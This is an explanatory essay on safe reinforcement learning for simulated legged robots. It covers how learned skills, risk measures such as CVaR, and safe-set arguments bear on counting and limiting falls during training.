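# Risk-aware planning over learned skills for safe reinforcement learning

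## What it means to learn safely with skills

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to do little harm, often including while it is still learning. A common test case is a simulated robot with legs. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, trained several, including the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid. Each robot receives reward for moving forward, minus a small deduction for large actions. Each fall counts as a safety violation and ends the attempt. The standard versions of these tasks also give a constant bonus for staying upright, which Thomas and colleagues removed so that the reward would not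 include the safety objective.

A robot that learns to run by reinforcement learning falls many times before it runs well. In simulation a fall only wastes computing time, but on a real machine it may break something. One proposal for reducing falls is to let the agent choose among skills and estimate the risk of each one before executing it. Skills are short learned behaviours, such as a stride or a step that restores balance.

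### Rewards, costs and limits

Reinforcement learning is usually formalized as a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent observes a state s (for the Hopper, roughly the positions and velocities of its joints) and picks an action a (the commands to its motors). The environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state. The agent picks actions according to a policy π, which gives a probability distribution over actions for every state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stop. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor γ slightly below 1 gives later rewards less weight.

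A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost c, which records harm. For the legged robot c is 1 when it falls and 0 otherwise. The problem becomes

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(s, a)] ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer sets. Keeping cost apart from reward spares the designer from fixing in advance how many metres of running are worth one fall. Many algorithms bring the two together again during training. They maximise reward minus λ times cost, and raise the multiplier λ whenever the cost exceeds its limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the popularity of the formulation to this convenience: cost has the same additive structure as reward, so the same machinery handles both.

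A limit on expected cost can permit policies whose worst episodes are different. Suppose that episodes continue after a fall, that there is no discounting, and that the limit d is 0.1. A policy that falls once in every tenth episode meets the limit exactly, and so does one that falls ten times in every hundredth episode and never otherwise. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, can distinguish these policies for a designer who worries about the worst episodes. A chance constraint, which keeps the probability of a bad event below a stated limit, would favour the second policy, since only one in a hundred of its episodes contains a fall.

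A bound on the expected number of violations is also a bound on the probability of at least one violation, because that probability can never exceed the expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation. For an episode of T + 1 steps, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to every unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to every safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. The δ terms add up to δ over the episode, so the expected number of unsafe steps, and therefore the probability of ever being unsafe, is at most δ. With γ below 1, the bound can fail by an amount of order δT(1 − γ). Keeping the probability below δ does not guarantee that a policy meets the cumulative limit, since it may, for instance, enter the unsafe region rarely but stay there a long time.

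Much of the work on legged robots uses a stricter setting, in which the first violation ends the episode. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) adopts this setting for Safe Skill Planning, a method that adds a risk predictor to learned skills. Each episode then contains at most one violation, so without discounting, the expected cost of an episode is the probability that it ends in a violation.

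The word "strict" may mislead, though, because the rule stops the episode but does not stop the robot from falling again in the next one. Over a budget of one million time steps, a robot that falls after every 100 steps accumulates 10,000 falls, while one that lasts 1,000 steps before each fall accumulates 1,000. The total over a fixed number of steps therefore reflects how long the robot stays up as well as whether it eventually falls. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets a much harder requirement, that the constraint must hold with probability one, even during training.

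### Three counts of violations

The limit d applies to the policy that solves the problem, not to the worse policies that the agent executes while it is still learning, so a method can produce a policy that respects the limit after thousands of falls. That is why Thomas and colleagues plot the current policy's reward against the total number of violations so far. The better method has the higher curve at the same number of violations. The claim that skills make exploration safer is about these training-time violations. Someone who trains in simulation and puts only the result on a real robot may care only about the finished policy's violations.

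Most methods learn skills from demonstration data, which is behaviour recorded before online learning starts. The person or agent that produced the data may have had accidents in doing so, and these form a separate count from the accidents during online learning. In their experiments, Zhang and Guo took 100,000 recorded transitions from an agent that had trained for 10 million time steps with the method of Thomas and colleagues. Their own agent then trained online for 1 million steps. The violation totals they report cover only this online phase, so they leave out the earlier agent's falls.

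Whether this is a fault depends on the intended use. If a company already has recordings from human operators, any accidents behind them have already happened, and reusing the recordings causes no more. If engineers must first train an agent on the same kind of robot to obtain the recordings, a comparison with an agent that learns from scratch should include that first agent's falls.

Data collection before policy learning is a borderline case. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) first take 30,000 random steps in the environment to pretrain a cost model and a world model (a learned model that predicts what follows from an action). Violations during these steps should count as training-time violations because they happen on the same machine, even if the policy has not yet learned anything.

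### From options to latent skills

The classical formal model of a skill is the option, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999. An option has a set of states where it can start, an internal policy that picks actions while it runs, and a rule for stopping. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves the word "skill" for options that describe local and reusable behaviour. For the Hopper, a "regain balance" option could start whenever the body leans too far, control the leg step by step, and stop once the body is upright. A higher-level policy treats the whole sequence as one decision, but the internal policy still sees the state at every step, so it can react if the foot slips.

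Options of this kind need a person or an algorithm to decide which behaviours are useful. A more recent approach extracts them from unlabelled recordings. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, define a skill as a sequence of H consecutive actions and represent it as a vector z, called a latent skill. Zhang and Guo later used the skill model from this method, SPiRL, for legged robots, with H = 10 and a vector of ten numbers. The robot arm in the kitchen task of Pertsch and colleagues takes nine numbers per action, so a z of ten numbers would replace the ninety needed for ten actions.

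Four neural networks share the work. The encoder reads ten recorded actions and outputs a distribution over z. The decoder takes a sample of z and tries to restore the ten actions. The two train together on random pieces of the recordings, and for a piece **a** the training objective is

E[log p(**a** | z)] − β · KL(q(z | **a**), N(0, I)).

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the actions well. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It keeps the encoder's output q close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random z drawn from that distribution also decodes into a plausible action sequence. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

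The skill prior, the third network, takes only the state in which a recorded piece begins as input and learns to predict the encoder's distribution over z. After training, it proposes skills for a given state. For an arm that already holds a kettle, for example, lifting is more promising than sweeping. Pertsch and colleagues chose a training loss that makes the prior cover all the skills that the data contain for a situation. This coverage can both help and harm safety, since the prior also assigns probability to careless behaviour in the recordings.

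The high-level policy is the fourth network and the only one SPiRL trains online. It observes the state and chooses a z, the decoder turns z into ten actions, and the robot executes them. The policy then receives the sum of the ten rewards and chooses again, so an episode of 1,000 steps contains 100 choices. The policy is trained to maximise total reward minus a weighted penalty for diverging from the skill prior, and the algorithm adjusts the weight to keep the divergence near a preset target. The penalty discourages the policy from departing from the recorded behaviour but doesn't prevent it from doing so when the reward is high enough.

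In option terms, a latent skill of this kind can start in any state and stops after H steps. Its internal policy does not depend on the state, because the SPiRL decoder receives only z. Pertsch and colleagues also tried a decoder that receives the state at the start of the skill, but it made learning less stable and still had no information about what happened in steps two to ten.

### Why skills might make exploration safer, and why they might not

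The simplest argument that skills make learning safer is that an agent using them makes fewer decisions, and so has fewer chances to make a bad one. Suppose each action has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a fall. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one fall is about 63%. If the same actions are grouped into 100 skills of ten, and each skill is exactly as dangerous as the ten actions inside it, the chance is still 63%. If each skill is only as dangerous as one of the original actions, the chance drops to about 10%. Making fewer decisions therefore reduces risk only to the extent that the ten actions in a skill are safer as a sequence than ten actions chosen one at a time.

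There is reason to expect learned skills to make exploration safer. The decoder learned from action sequences that a competent agent or person had executed, whereas a beginner that explores with single actions moves its motors more or less at random. Pertsch and colleagues suggest that in applications such as driving, where random exploration is dangerous, a prior learned from human demonstrations could steer the agent towards safe skills. Their maze experiment lends some support. Skills drawn from the prior took the agent through doorways and along corridors, while skills drawn uniformly often ended in collisions. This suggests that avoiding collisions depended largely on knowing which skill suits which state, and not on the skills alone. However, the experiment measured how widely the agent explored and whether it reached the goal, but not collisions.

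Gorbov and colleagues give a different argument for hierarchy. A flat method, which chooses single actions directly, must trade reward against cost over the entire task. In their design, a high-level policy sets a nearby subgoal every k steps, and the low-level policy only has to reach it safely, which is a shorter and easier problem. But they found that this design can still fail. A subgoal may be in a safe place but behind an obstacle, so that the low-level policy faces a long detour it cannot manage. A mobile robot may also accelerate too hard on its way to a subgoal that is itself safe. They added further safety terms at both levels for these cases.

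The main structural worry is that the agent commits to a skill's whole sequence of actions. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if no violation has occurred yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to one, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop even with the brakes fully on. Suppose the Hopper begins a ten-action stride and its foot slips at the third action. A flat policy can correct at the fourth, but a SPiRL-style agent plays out the remaining seven actions as planned, and by its next decision the robot may be in an irrecoverable state or on the ground. Shorter skills would reduce this risk, but Pertsch and colleagues found that skills that are too short lose the benefit of planning over longer stretches.

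Staying close to the data also offers less protection than it seems to. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) point out in *SAFER* that designers usually train skill priors only on safe, successful behaviour, so unsafe actions fall outside the training data. Deep generative models handle such inputs badly and sometimes assign them a higher likelihood than familiar ones. On held-out data from a robotic grasping task, an existing prior called PARROT gave high likelihood to unsafe actions. PARROT proposes one action per time step, so this finding concerns learned priors and does not show the effect of committing to a multi-step skill. It still weakens the argument that staying close to the data keeps a robot safe, because a robot in training keeps reaching states that its demonstrators never visited.

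These considerations do not settle whether skills make exploration safer, and their relative weight probably varies with the robot, the length of the skills and the quality of the recordings. A fair test has to separate the effects of the components. Pertsch and colleagues did this for task success by comparing skills with a prior, skills without one, and a prior over single actions. In the maze, only the agent with both skills and a prior learned to reach the goal. A test of safety would need the same kind of comparison, but would measure violations during training. It would also have to vary the risk predictor separately, since a flat agent can use one too.

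## Measuring the risk of a skill

A planner that chooses among skills needs a numerical measure of each skill's risk before the robot moves. Let C be the total cost of executing a skill from a particular state, for instance the sum of the step costs over a ten-action stride. C is random because the same ten motor commands may end in a clean landing or a slip. Several statistics can summarise the distribution of C, and they can rank the same two skills differently by risk.

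### Four summaries of one distribution

The expected cost E[C] is the average over all executions. The violation probability P(C > 0) is the share of executions in which any harm occurs. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest threshold v for which P(C ≤ v) is at least 1 − α, so the cost exceeds it in at most a fraction α of executions. CVaR averages the costs in the worst fraction α. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that one can write it as a minimisation:

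CVaR(C) = min over v of { v + E[max(0, C − v)] / α }.

Here v is a trial threshold, and max(0, C − v) is the amount by which the cost exceeds it. The expectation averages this excess over all executions, and dividing by α turns it into an average over only the worst fraction α. Raising v slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(C > v)/α times that amount. The sum therefore falls while P(C > v) is greater than α and rises once it is smaller. The minimum lies at the value at risk, as Xia and Glynn (2022) note in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, so one calculation yields both measures. At α = 1, CVaR equals the expected cost, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the highest possible cost.

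Notation varies between papers. Xia and Glynn use α for the confidence level, as do Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, so an α of 0.95 in their papers corresponds to a tail level of 5%. Other papers apply CVaR to rewards, where the lower tail is the dangerous one.

Skill A might be a fast stride that ends in a hard fall 1% of the time, with a cost of 100. Skill B might be a crouched step that scrapes a knee 20% of the time, with a cost of 6. Both have a cost of 0 otherwise.

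| Measure | Skill A | Skill B | Safer skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1.2 | A |
| Violation probability | 1% | 20% | A |
| VaR, α = 5% | 0 | 6 | A |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 5 | 6 | A |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 20 | 6 | B |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 100 | 6 | B |

At α = 5%, skill A's worst outcomes are the 1% with a cost of 100 and another 4% with a cost of 0, which average 20. Skill B's worst 5% all have a cost of 6. The preference switches from B to A as α rises past 1/6, so designers who set α at 5% and 20% would choose different skills from the same data. The designer has to choose α based on how much they care about rare, severe outcomes, because the mathematics doesn't determine the right value.

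Value at risk is 0 for skill A and would still be 0 if the rare fall had a cost of a million, because the measure does not depend on the size of losses beyond the threshold. The value at risk of a sequence of skills can also exceed the sum of their individual values. Suppose that two skills each have an independent 4% chance of incurring a cost of 1. At α = 5%, each has a value at risk of 0, but together they cause some harm in 7.8% of cases, so the pair has a value at risk of 1. CVaR is subadditive, so the CVaR of a sum never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs. Here each skill has a CVaR of 0.8, and the pair has a CVaR of about 1.03, well below the sum of 1.6. Adding up the CVaRs of the skills in a plan would give a cautious upper bound on the CVaR of the plan's total cost, provided that each skill's CVaR accounts for every state in which the skill might begin.

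Many papers describe CVaR more simply, as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the value at risk. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, point out that this is correct only if the probability of a cost exactly equal to the value at risk is zero. Safety costs usually violate this condition because most executions cost exactly 0. Skill A's value at risk is 0 and all its costs are at least 0, so the simpler description gives its average cost, 1, instead of the correct CVaR, 20. The minimisation formula avoids this problem.

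### When the cost is only 0 or 1

Where the first fall ends the episode, a skill costs 1 with some probability p and 0 otherwise. For v between 0 and 1, the expression inside the minimum is

v + p(1 − v)/α.

This is a straight line in v, so its lowest point is at one end: p/α at v = 0, or 1 at v = 1. Values of v outside this range only make the expression larger. Hence

CVaR(C) = min(1, p/α).

At α = 5%, a skill with a 1% chance of a fall has a CVaR of 0.2, and one with a 2% chance has 0.4. CVaR ranks skills in the same order as p until p reaches α, after which every skill has a CVaR of 1. A planner that used CVaR would therefore assign the same risk to a skill with a 6% chance of a fall as to one with a 60% chance. This could matter a good deal early in training, when the robot is often off balance and perhaps no available skill has a risk below 5%.

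Limiting CVaR to at most some d < 1 also adds nothing, because it is equivalent to the chance constraint p ≤ αd. In the setting of Zhang and Guo, a learned risk predictor that outputs p already provides all the information that the CVaR of the skill's cost would.

CVaR adds information when the severity of harm varies, either because a fast impact does more harm than a slow one or because violations do not end the episode and can accumulate. Suppose that a ten-action skill has a 10% chance of entering a forbidden area for one step, while another has a 2% chance of getting stuck there for all ten. With a cost of 1 per step, the second skill has the lower violation probability but the higher CVaR at α = 5%, 4 compared with 1. Its expected cost is also higher, 0.2 compared with 0.1, so a disagreement between violation probability and CVaR does not by itself show that a planner needs CVaR. A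 planner does need it to compare skills A and B, because there the expected cost also misses the rare severe outcome.

### Estimating the tail from samples

A planner rarely knows the distribution of C, but it can draw N sample outcomes and average the αN highest costs. The samples usually come from a learned model, because executing a dangerous skill hundreds of times would be unsafe. When αN is not a whole number, the next-highest cost is weighted by the fractional part. With 512 samples at α = 5%, αN is 25.6, so the estimate adds the 25 highest costs to 0.6 times the next one and divides by 25.6. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost with Performance Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) expresses this estimator as the same minimisation over v, with a sample average in place of the expectation, and gives a version for samples with unequal weights.

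Only about 25 of the 512 samples determine the estimate, so it is noisier than an ordinary mean. For skill A, a set of 512 samples contains about five outcomes with a cost of 100, give or take two, so the estimate is about 20 with a standard deviation of about 9. Skill B's estimate is almost always exactly 6. The planner picks the wrong skill if skill A's samples include at most one of these outcomes, which happens about 3.6% of the time. With 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that none appears, and skill A then looks free of risk.

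Drawing more samples removes this noise but does not correct errors in the model that produces them. Pariente and Indelman use a bound on the effect of model errors. If costs lie in a range of width R, and the model's probability of a cost at or below any given level is wrong by at most ε, then the CVaR is wrong by at most Rε/α. For skill A, a model that has never seen the 1% outcome has ε = 0.01 and R = 100, so at α = 5% the error can reach 20. It does, because the true CVaR is 20 and the model's is 0. The expected cost under the same model would be wrong by only 1. A smaller α puts more weight on severe events, but it also increases the effect of the model's errors about them.

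### Chance and ignorance

Sampled outcomes can differ because the environment is random, as when a foot lands on loose gravel, or because the agent does not yet know how the environment behaves. Suppose one skill has a known 10% chance of a violation, and another has a chance of either 0 or 20%, depending on whether the floor is slippery. If the agent considers both cases equally likely, each skill has a 10% chance of a violation on the next execution. Over a hundred executions, however, the first skill will cause about ten violations, while the second will cause either none or about twenty. The agent could learn from a few trials whether the floor is slippery, but no amount of experience will remove the first skill's 10% risk.

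The CVaR of the 0-or-1 cost cannot distinguish the two skills, since both score 1 at α = 5%. A planner could instead apply CVaR to its uncertain estimate of p, averaging p over the worst 5% of possibilities. The known skill then scores 10% and the uncertain one 20%. This calculation penalizes uncertainty about p, and it can add information even when harm is all or nothing.

Studies do not always separate these two uses. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, fitted a CVaR model to people's choices in a game whose reward probabilities drifted over time. They acknowledge that their measure, which they applied to the estimated probabilities, captures both kinds of aversion. In one of their simulations, the agent first has to choose an option that later stops giving rewards. An agent that considers only averages switches to the alternative on trial 10. Agents with tail levels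 of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switch on trials 11, 12 and 13, respectively, because they have less information about the alternative. If a robot in training avoids every unfamiliar skill for the same reason, it may never learn that some of them are safe.

Chow and colleagues connect the two kinds of uncertainty in another way, by showing that CVaR equals the highest expected cost under a limited error in the model. The error can make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. At α = 5%, the factor is 20, which can raise skill A's 1% chance to 20%, for an expected cost of 20. For skill B, a factor of five is enough to raise the 20% chance to certainty, for an expected cost of 6. These expected costs equal the CVaRs in the table.

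Over a sequence of steps, the adversary can multiply each transition probability by a factor, but the product of the factors along any trajectory may not exceed 1/α. In a ten-action skill with α = 5%, it could make one bad transition 20 times as likely, or make a bad transition about 1.35 times as likely at each step. This limit prevents the adversary from making the worst outcome happen at every step.

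This reading gives a reason to use CVaR when the agent plans with an imperfect model, but CVaR can't protect against outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability. If the recordings contain no falls and the model therefore gives them zero probability, multiplying that by 20 still gives zero, and no choice of α will make the planner cautious about falling. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) offers some practical support for the connection between CVaR and robustness to model error. The researchers trained simulated robots under a CVaR constraint, then disturbed the physics or the robots' observations, and found that the policies held up better than those of other methods. However, their constraint applied to low reward, and they did not measure safety violations.

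### Why the risk of a whole episode is harder

A SPiRL-style latent skill fixes its actions in advance, so sampling is enough to estimate its CVaR. Methods that constrain an option's CVaR during training, or that plan over several skills, have a harder problem because they must choose behaviour that controls the CVaR of a total accumulated over time.

Reinforcement learning normally handles long sequences by dynamic programming. The expected cost from a state equals the expected cost of the next decision plus the average of the expected costs from the states that may follow. An algorithm can therefore work backwards, and the best decision in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. This works because an average of averages is the overall average, a property that CVaR generally lacks. Xia and Glynn attribute the problem to the threshold v, because each outcome's contribution to the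 CVaR depends on v, which is a quantile of a distribution that depends partly on later decisions.

A two-stage problem from Gagne and Dayan, restated here with costs instead of rewards, shows what can go wrong. A skill leaves the robot steady in 90% of cases, at no cost, and off balance in the other 10%. Once it is off balance, a cautious recovery always costs 2, while a bold recovery costs 1 with probability 90% and 4 with probability 10%. If α is 10% and risk is measured from the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those in which the robot loses its balance. The bold recovery costs 1.3 on average in those cases and the cautious one costs 2, so the best plan is the bold recovery.

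Once the robot has lost its balance, a planner that applies α = 10% to the remaining cost evaluates only the worst tenth of outcomes from that point. The bold recovery now has a CVaR of 4 and the cautious one still has 2, so the planner switches from the bold recovery to the cautious one. Researchers call this time inconsistency. Any planner that recomputes CVaR with the same α at each skill boundary can have this problem. In this example, the robot's CVaR measured from the start is 2, although 1.3 was available.

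### Keeping track of accumulated cost

In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott found a way to restore dynamic programming. If v is fixed, the only part of the formula that depends on behaviour is the ordinary expectation E[max(0, total cost − v)]. An algorithm can minimise this if the state includes how much of v the agent has already used up. Chow and Ghavamzadeh therefore add a number s to the state in the learning problem. It starts at v, falls with every cost, and is rescaled for the discount factor. If s is below zero when the episode ends, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the shortfall. The best policy then depends only on the current state, the time step and the accumulated cost.

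The right threshold in the recovery problem is v = 0. A robot that has lost its balance still has s = 0, so every further unit of cost counts in full. It therefore compares 1.3 with 2 and stays with the bold recovery.

The drawback is that v is unknown in advance, so an algorithm must solve a separate planning problem for each candidate value. Xia and Glynn consider this too computationally demanding in general. The search may be easier when each safety cost is 0 or 1. Without discounting, the total cost is then a whole number, and because the formula's slope changes only at possible totals, the algorithm only has to try whole-number values of v.

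Chow and Ghavamzadeh avoid the separate search by learning v alongside the policy. Their algorithm collects a batch of trajectories, adjusts v until about a fraction α of them have a higher cost, and updates the policy and the constraint's multiplier more slowly. They prove convergence only to a local solution. Learning is also likely to be slow, because only trajectories with a cost of at least v contribute to the CVaR part of the policy update, which is roughly one in twenty at α = 5%.

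### A decomposition that turned out to be wrong

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level to the state instead of the accumulated cost. They built on a result by Pflug and Pichler, which splits the CVaR of a fixed policy into CVaRs at the next states, each with its own α. In the recovery problem, α would change from 10% at the start to 100% once the robot is off balance. The planner would then compare plain averages and keep to its plan. The approach is attractive because the risk level always lies between 0 and 1 and a single computation was supposed to give the best policy for every α. Many later algorithms adopted it.

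*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the decomposition can fail, however finely one divides the risk levels. The paper's counterexample uses rewards, so higher is better, and a tail level of 50%, so CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes. The agent begins in one of two equally likely states. In one it always receives 10. In the other it can take a certain 0 or gamble, with a 60% chance of winning 100 and a 40% chance of losing 50. If it gambles, the worst half of all outcomes contains every loss of 50 and some of the 10s, and averages −14. If it takes the certain 0, the worst half averages 0, so the best achievable CVaR is 0, but the decomposition returns 4.

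The error comes from choosing the best action separately for each risk level. At levels near 100% the gamble looks best, because its average is 40, and at low levels the certain 0 looks best. In the robustness reading, this amounts to letting the agent choose its action after seeing which level the adversary picked, but a real agent has to commit to a policy first.

Because moving second can only help, the computed value is always at least as good as what any policy can achieve. In terms of cost, the planner would understate the tail risk, which is the wrong direction for a safety method to err. Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition remains valid for evaluating a fixed policy, and that tracking accumulated reward or cost is unaffected. The robustness interpretation also holds, since it describes the CVaR of a given policy and does not rely on the faulty step.

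### Applying CVaR at every decision

Another response is to have the planner minimise a nested risk measure, which is computed backwards from the last decision. It takes the CVaR of the cost after that decision, adds the cost before it, takes the CVaR of that sum over the preceding uncertainty, and so on back to the start. Dynamic programming works by construction, and the agent does not later reverse its plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) develops this approach for unbounded costs and cites a proof that only measures built by such iteration are time-consistent. Tracking accumulated cost also avoids reversals, because the agent keeps the evaluation it made at the start instead of making a new one.

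Nested CVaR can make an agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extended their two-stage problem so that a chain of unlikely events, with a total probability of one in ten thousand, could lead to a loss of 5. With α = 10% at each stage, the agent accepted a certain loss of 4 to avoid it. Similarly, suppose a robot falls only if it slips, with probability 5%, and then fails to recover, again with probability 5%. The chance of a fall is 0.25%, so if a fall counts as a loss of 1, ordinary CVaR at α = 5% is 0.05. Nested CVaR is 1, the same as for a certain fall, because it considers only the worst 5% of outcomes at each stage.

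Nested CVaR can also be less cautious than ordinary CVaR. For ten skills in a row, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a fall that ends the episode, ordinary CVaR at α = 5% is about 0.20 and nested CVaR is about 0.18. Nested CVaR is excessively cautious when harm requires several unlucky events in a row, which is common in robots that can recover from a stumble.

In a simulated grid, Gagne and Dayan compared the approaches at α = 0.18. The agent could reach a goal on the right for a reward of 3 or quit on the left for a loss of 2. Each move risked pushing it down towards a lava pit, where it would lose 15, and the risk was twice as high for moves to the right. The nested agent quit immediately. An agent that recomputed CVaR in every state set off for the goal but turned back after being pushed down. An agent that kept to its initial evaluation continued to the goal from every state. They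 computed this policy with the 2015 decomposition, so it may not be exactly optimal.

Nesting also compounds estimation errors. Pariente and Indelman note that the error bounds for nested CVaR grow as (1/α) to the power of the number of remaining decisions. Skills may help by reducing the number of decisions. To look 30 time steps ahead, a planner over single actions needs about 30 levels of nesting, while one over ten-action skills needs about three. At α = 5%, the factor for three levels is 8,000, which is still large, but for 30 levels the bound is too large to be useful.

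### Applying CVaR to each step's cost

A planner can also apply CVaR to the cost of each step. Xia and Glynn study the long-run CVaR of a single step's cost, with the example of an investor who cannot tolerate large losses along the way, even if the final result is good. If episodes have equal length, this measure gives the same score to a policy whose falls are spread over many episodes and a policy with equally many falls clustered in a few.

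Pariente and Indelman also use per-step CVaR, but to account for uncertainty about the agent's current state. The agent cannot fully observe its state, so it maintains a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. For example, a robot may be fairly sure that it is in a corridor but give some probability to being at the edge of a staircase. The usual planner averages the cost of an action over this belief. Their planner takes the CVaR of the cost over the belief, then adds up the expected values of these step costs as before. Existing planners need no other change, and the factor 1/α enters the error bound once and does not compound.

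The idea was tested in four simulated tasks, with 500 episodes for each planner and α = 10%. In a pursuit task, danger zones gave a reward of 10 with probability 90% and a loss of 90 otherwise. The average is zero, so a planner that maximizes average reward gains nothing by staying out. With POMCPOW, an existing planner, the change reduced the time in danger zones from 4.03 to 0.04 steps per episode. In a task of pushing an object past an obstacle, collisions fell from 2.79 to 1.66 per episode, but the share of episodes that reached the goal also fell from 64% to 33%. A nested-CVaR version of the same planner had 2.18 collisions per episode and reached the goal in 71% of episodes, a trade-off some designers would prefer.

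Pariente and Indelman's results only partly support their further claim that their planners had the best CVaR of total return in every task, which would suggest that reducing risk at each step is enough. With another base planner, PFT-DPW, the per-step version did better in all four tasks. With POMCPOW, the nested version did better in three of the four, although the difference was negligible in the pursuit task. These are point estimates without confidence intervals.

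They concede that per-step CVaR may underestimate the risk of a whole trajectory when costs are strongly correlated over time. The underestimate can be large even for a single skill, because the method applies CVaR only to uncertainty about the present state and averages over future events. If the agent observes its state fully and the cost depends only on state and action, there is no such uncertainty, and the objective reduces to ordinary expected cost. Skill A would then score 1 instead of 20, and the planner would choose it over skill B. For simulated legged robots, which observe their joint positions and velocities directly, per-step CVaR would add little or no caution about future falls.

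## What theory can guarantee over a whole training run

Even if each ten-action skill carries an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, an episode of 100 skills has a 9.5% chance of at least one. A training run of one million steps contains 100,000 skills, so if a new episode starts after each violation, the run will contain about 100 violations on average.

### Adding up small risks

Risks are seldom independent, because a worn joint or a slippery floor affects many skills at once. The union bound holds even when they are not independent, since the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their individual chances. For 100 skills at 0.1% each, the bound is 10%, only slightly above the figure for independent risks. The true chance may be much lower. For example, if episodes continue after a violation, and a loose joint in 0.1% of episodes makes every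 skill in them fail, then each skill has a risk of 0.1%, and so does the whole episode. The expected number of violations over 100,000 skills is still 100, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are related.

For the whole run, the union bound is 100, which is useless as a limit on a probability. To keep the chance of even one violation below 5%, a designer would have to reduce the average risk per skill to 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million. A designer who can tolerate a few falls doesn't need the risk to be this low, and would find the expected number of falls more useful.

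These sums apply to the true risks of the skills the agent executes, which may be higher than the predicted risks. A planner that picks the lowest of many noisy risk estimates tends to pick skills whose risk it has underestimated. A risk predictor can therefore be right on average over all skills and still underestimate the risk of the selected ones.

### Testing for a small risk

One way to bound a skill's risk is to execute it many times. If each execution independently has probability p of a violation, the probability of n executions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After n executions without a violation, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Bounding the risk below 0.001 takes about 3,000 executions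 without a violation, or about 4,700 executions if one violation occurs.

A skill also has to be much safer than 0.001 to pass reliably. If its risk is exactly 0.001, it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 executions without a violation, and those executions will cause three violations on average. To pass 95% of the time, it needs a risk of about one in 58,000. Testing for the target risk of one in two million would take six million clean executions, or 60 million time steps with ten-action skills, which is 60 times the length of the training run.

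The rule also assumes that the skill and the mix of starting states will be the same in later use as in the test. Training changes both, since the high-level policy keeps moving to new states and, with latent skills, may never choose the same vector twice. Pooling the executions of many different skills bounds only their average risk. A guarantee that holds from the first training step must rely on assumptions about how the robot moves, because the necessary data do not exist yet.

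### When safe skills lead somewhere unsafe

The sums so far take for granted that a low-risk skill is available at every decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) gives a recursion for the probability that an option o is safe from state s:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o)) ].

Here a is the option's action, s′ is the next state, and β(s′) is the probability that the option stops there. If it stops, only the safety of the last action counts. If it continues, the recursion also multiplies by the safety probability of the remaining steps. The result is a correct safety probability for the option itself, but it ignores what can happen after the option ends.

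Suppose the Hopper can choose between a leap that is 99.9% safe and a crouched step that is 99.5% safe. The leap leaves the body leaning so far forward that every skill available next has at least a 50% chance of a fall, while the crouched step leaves it upright. A planner that compares only the 99.9% and the 99.5% picks the leap.

To rule this out, there must be a set W of states from each of which the agent has at least one skill that runs without a violation and ends in W. If the agent starts in W and chooses only such skills, it never commits a violation, because another safe skill is always available when one ends. A probabilistic version is more realistic. If each chosen skill has probability at least 1 − p of both avoiding violations and ending in W, the probability that any of n skills causes a violation or ends outside W is at most np. The recursion can be used here if it is changed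 to count a stop as safe only when s′ is in W.

For a problem with few states, an algorithm can find W by starting with all states that are not violations, deleting those from which no skill leads safely back into the set, and repeating until nothing changes. For a robot with continuous joint angles, an algorithm can only approximate W.

W is related to the feasible set that *FAITH* (2026) defines for deterministic dynamics, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid harm forever. W can be considerably smaller because a skill-based agent can use only the behaviour in its library. For example, a stumbling Hopper may be able to recover with the right ten motor commands, but if the decoder cannot produce them, the state is in the feasible set and not in W. A planner cannot remove this limitation of skills by estimating risk more accurately.

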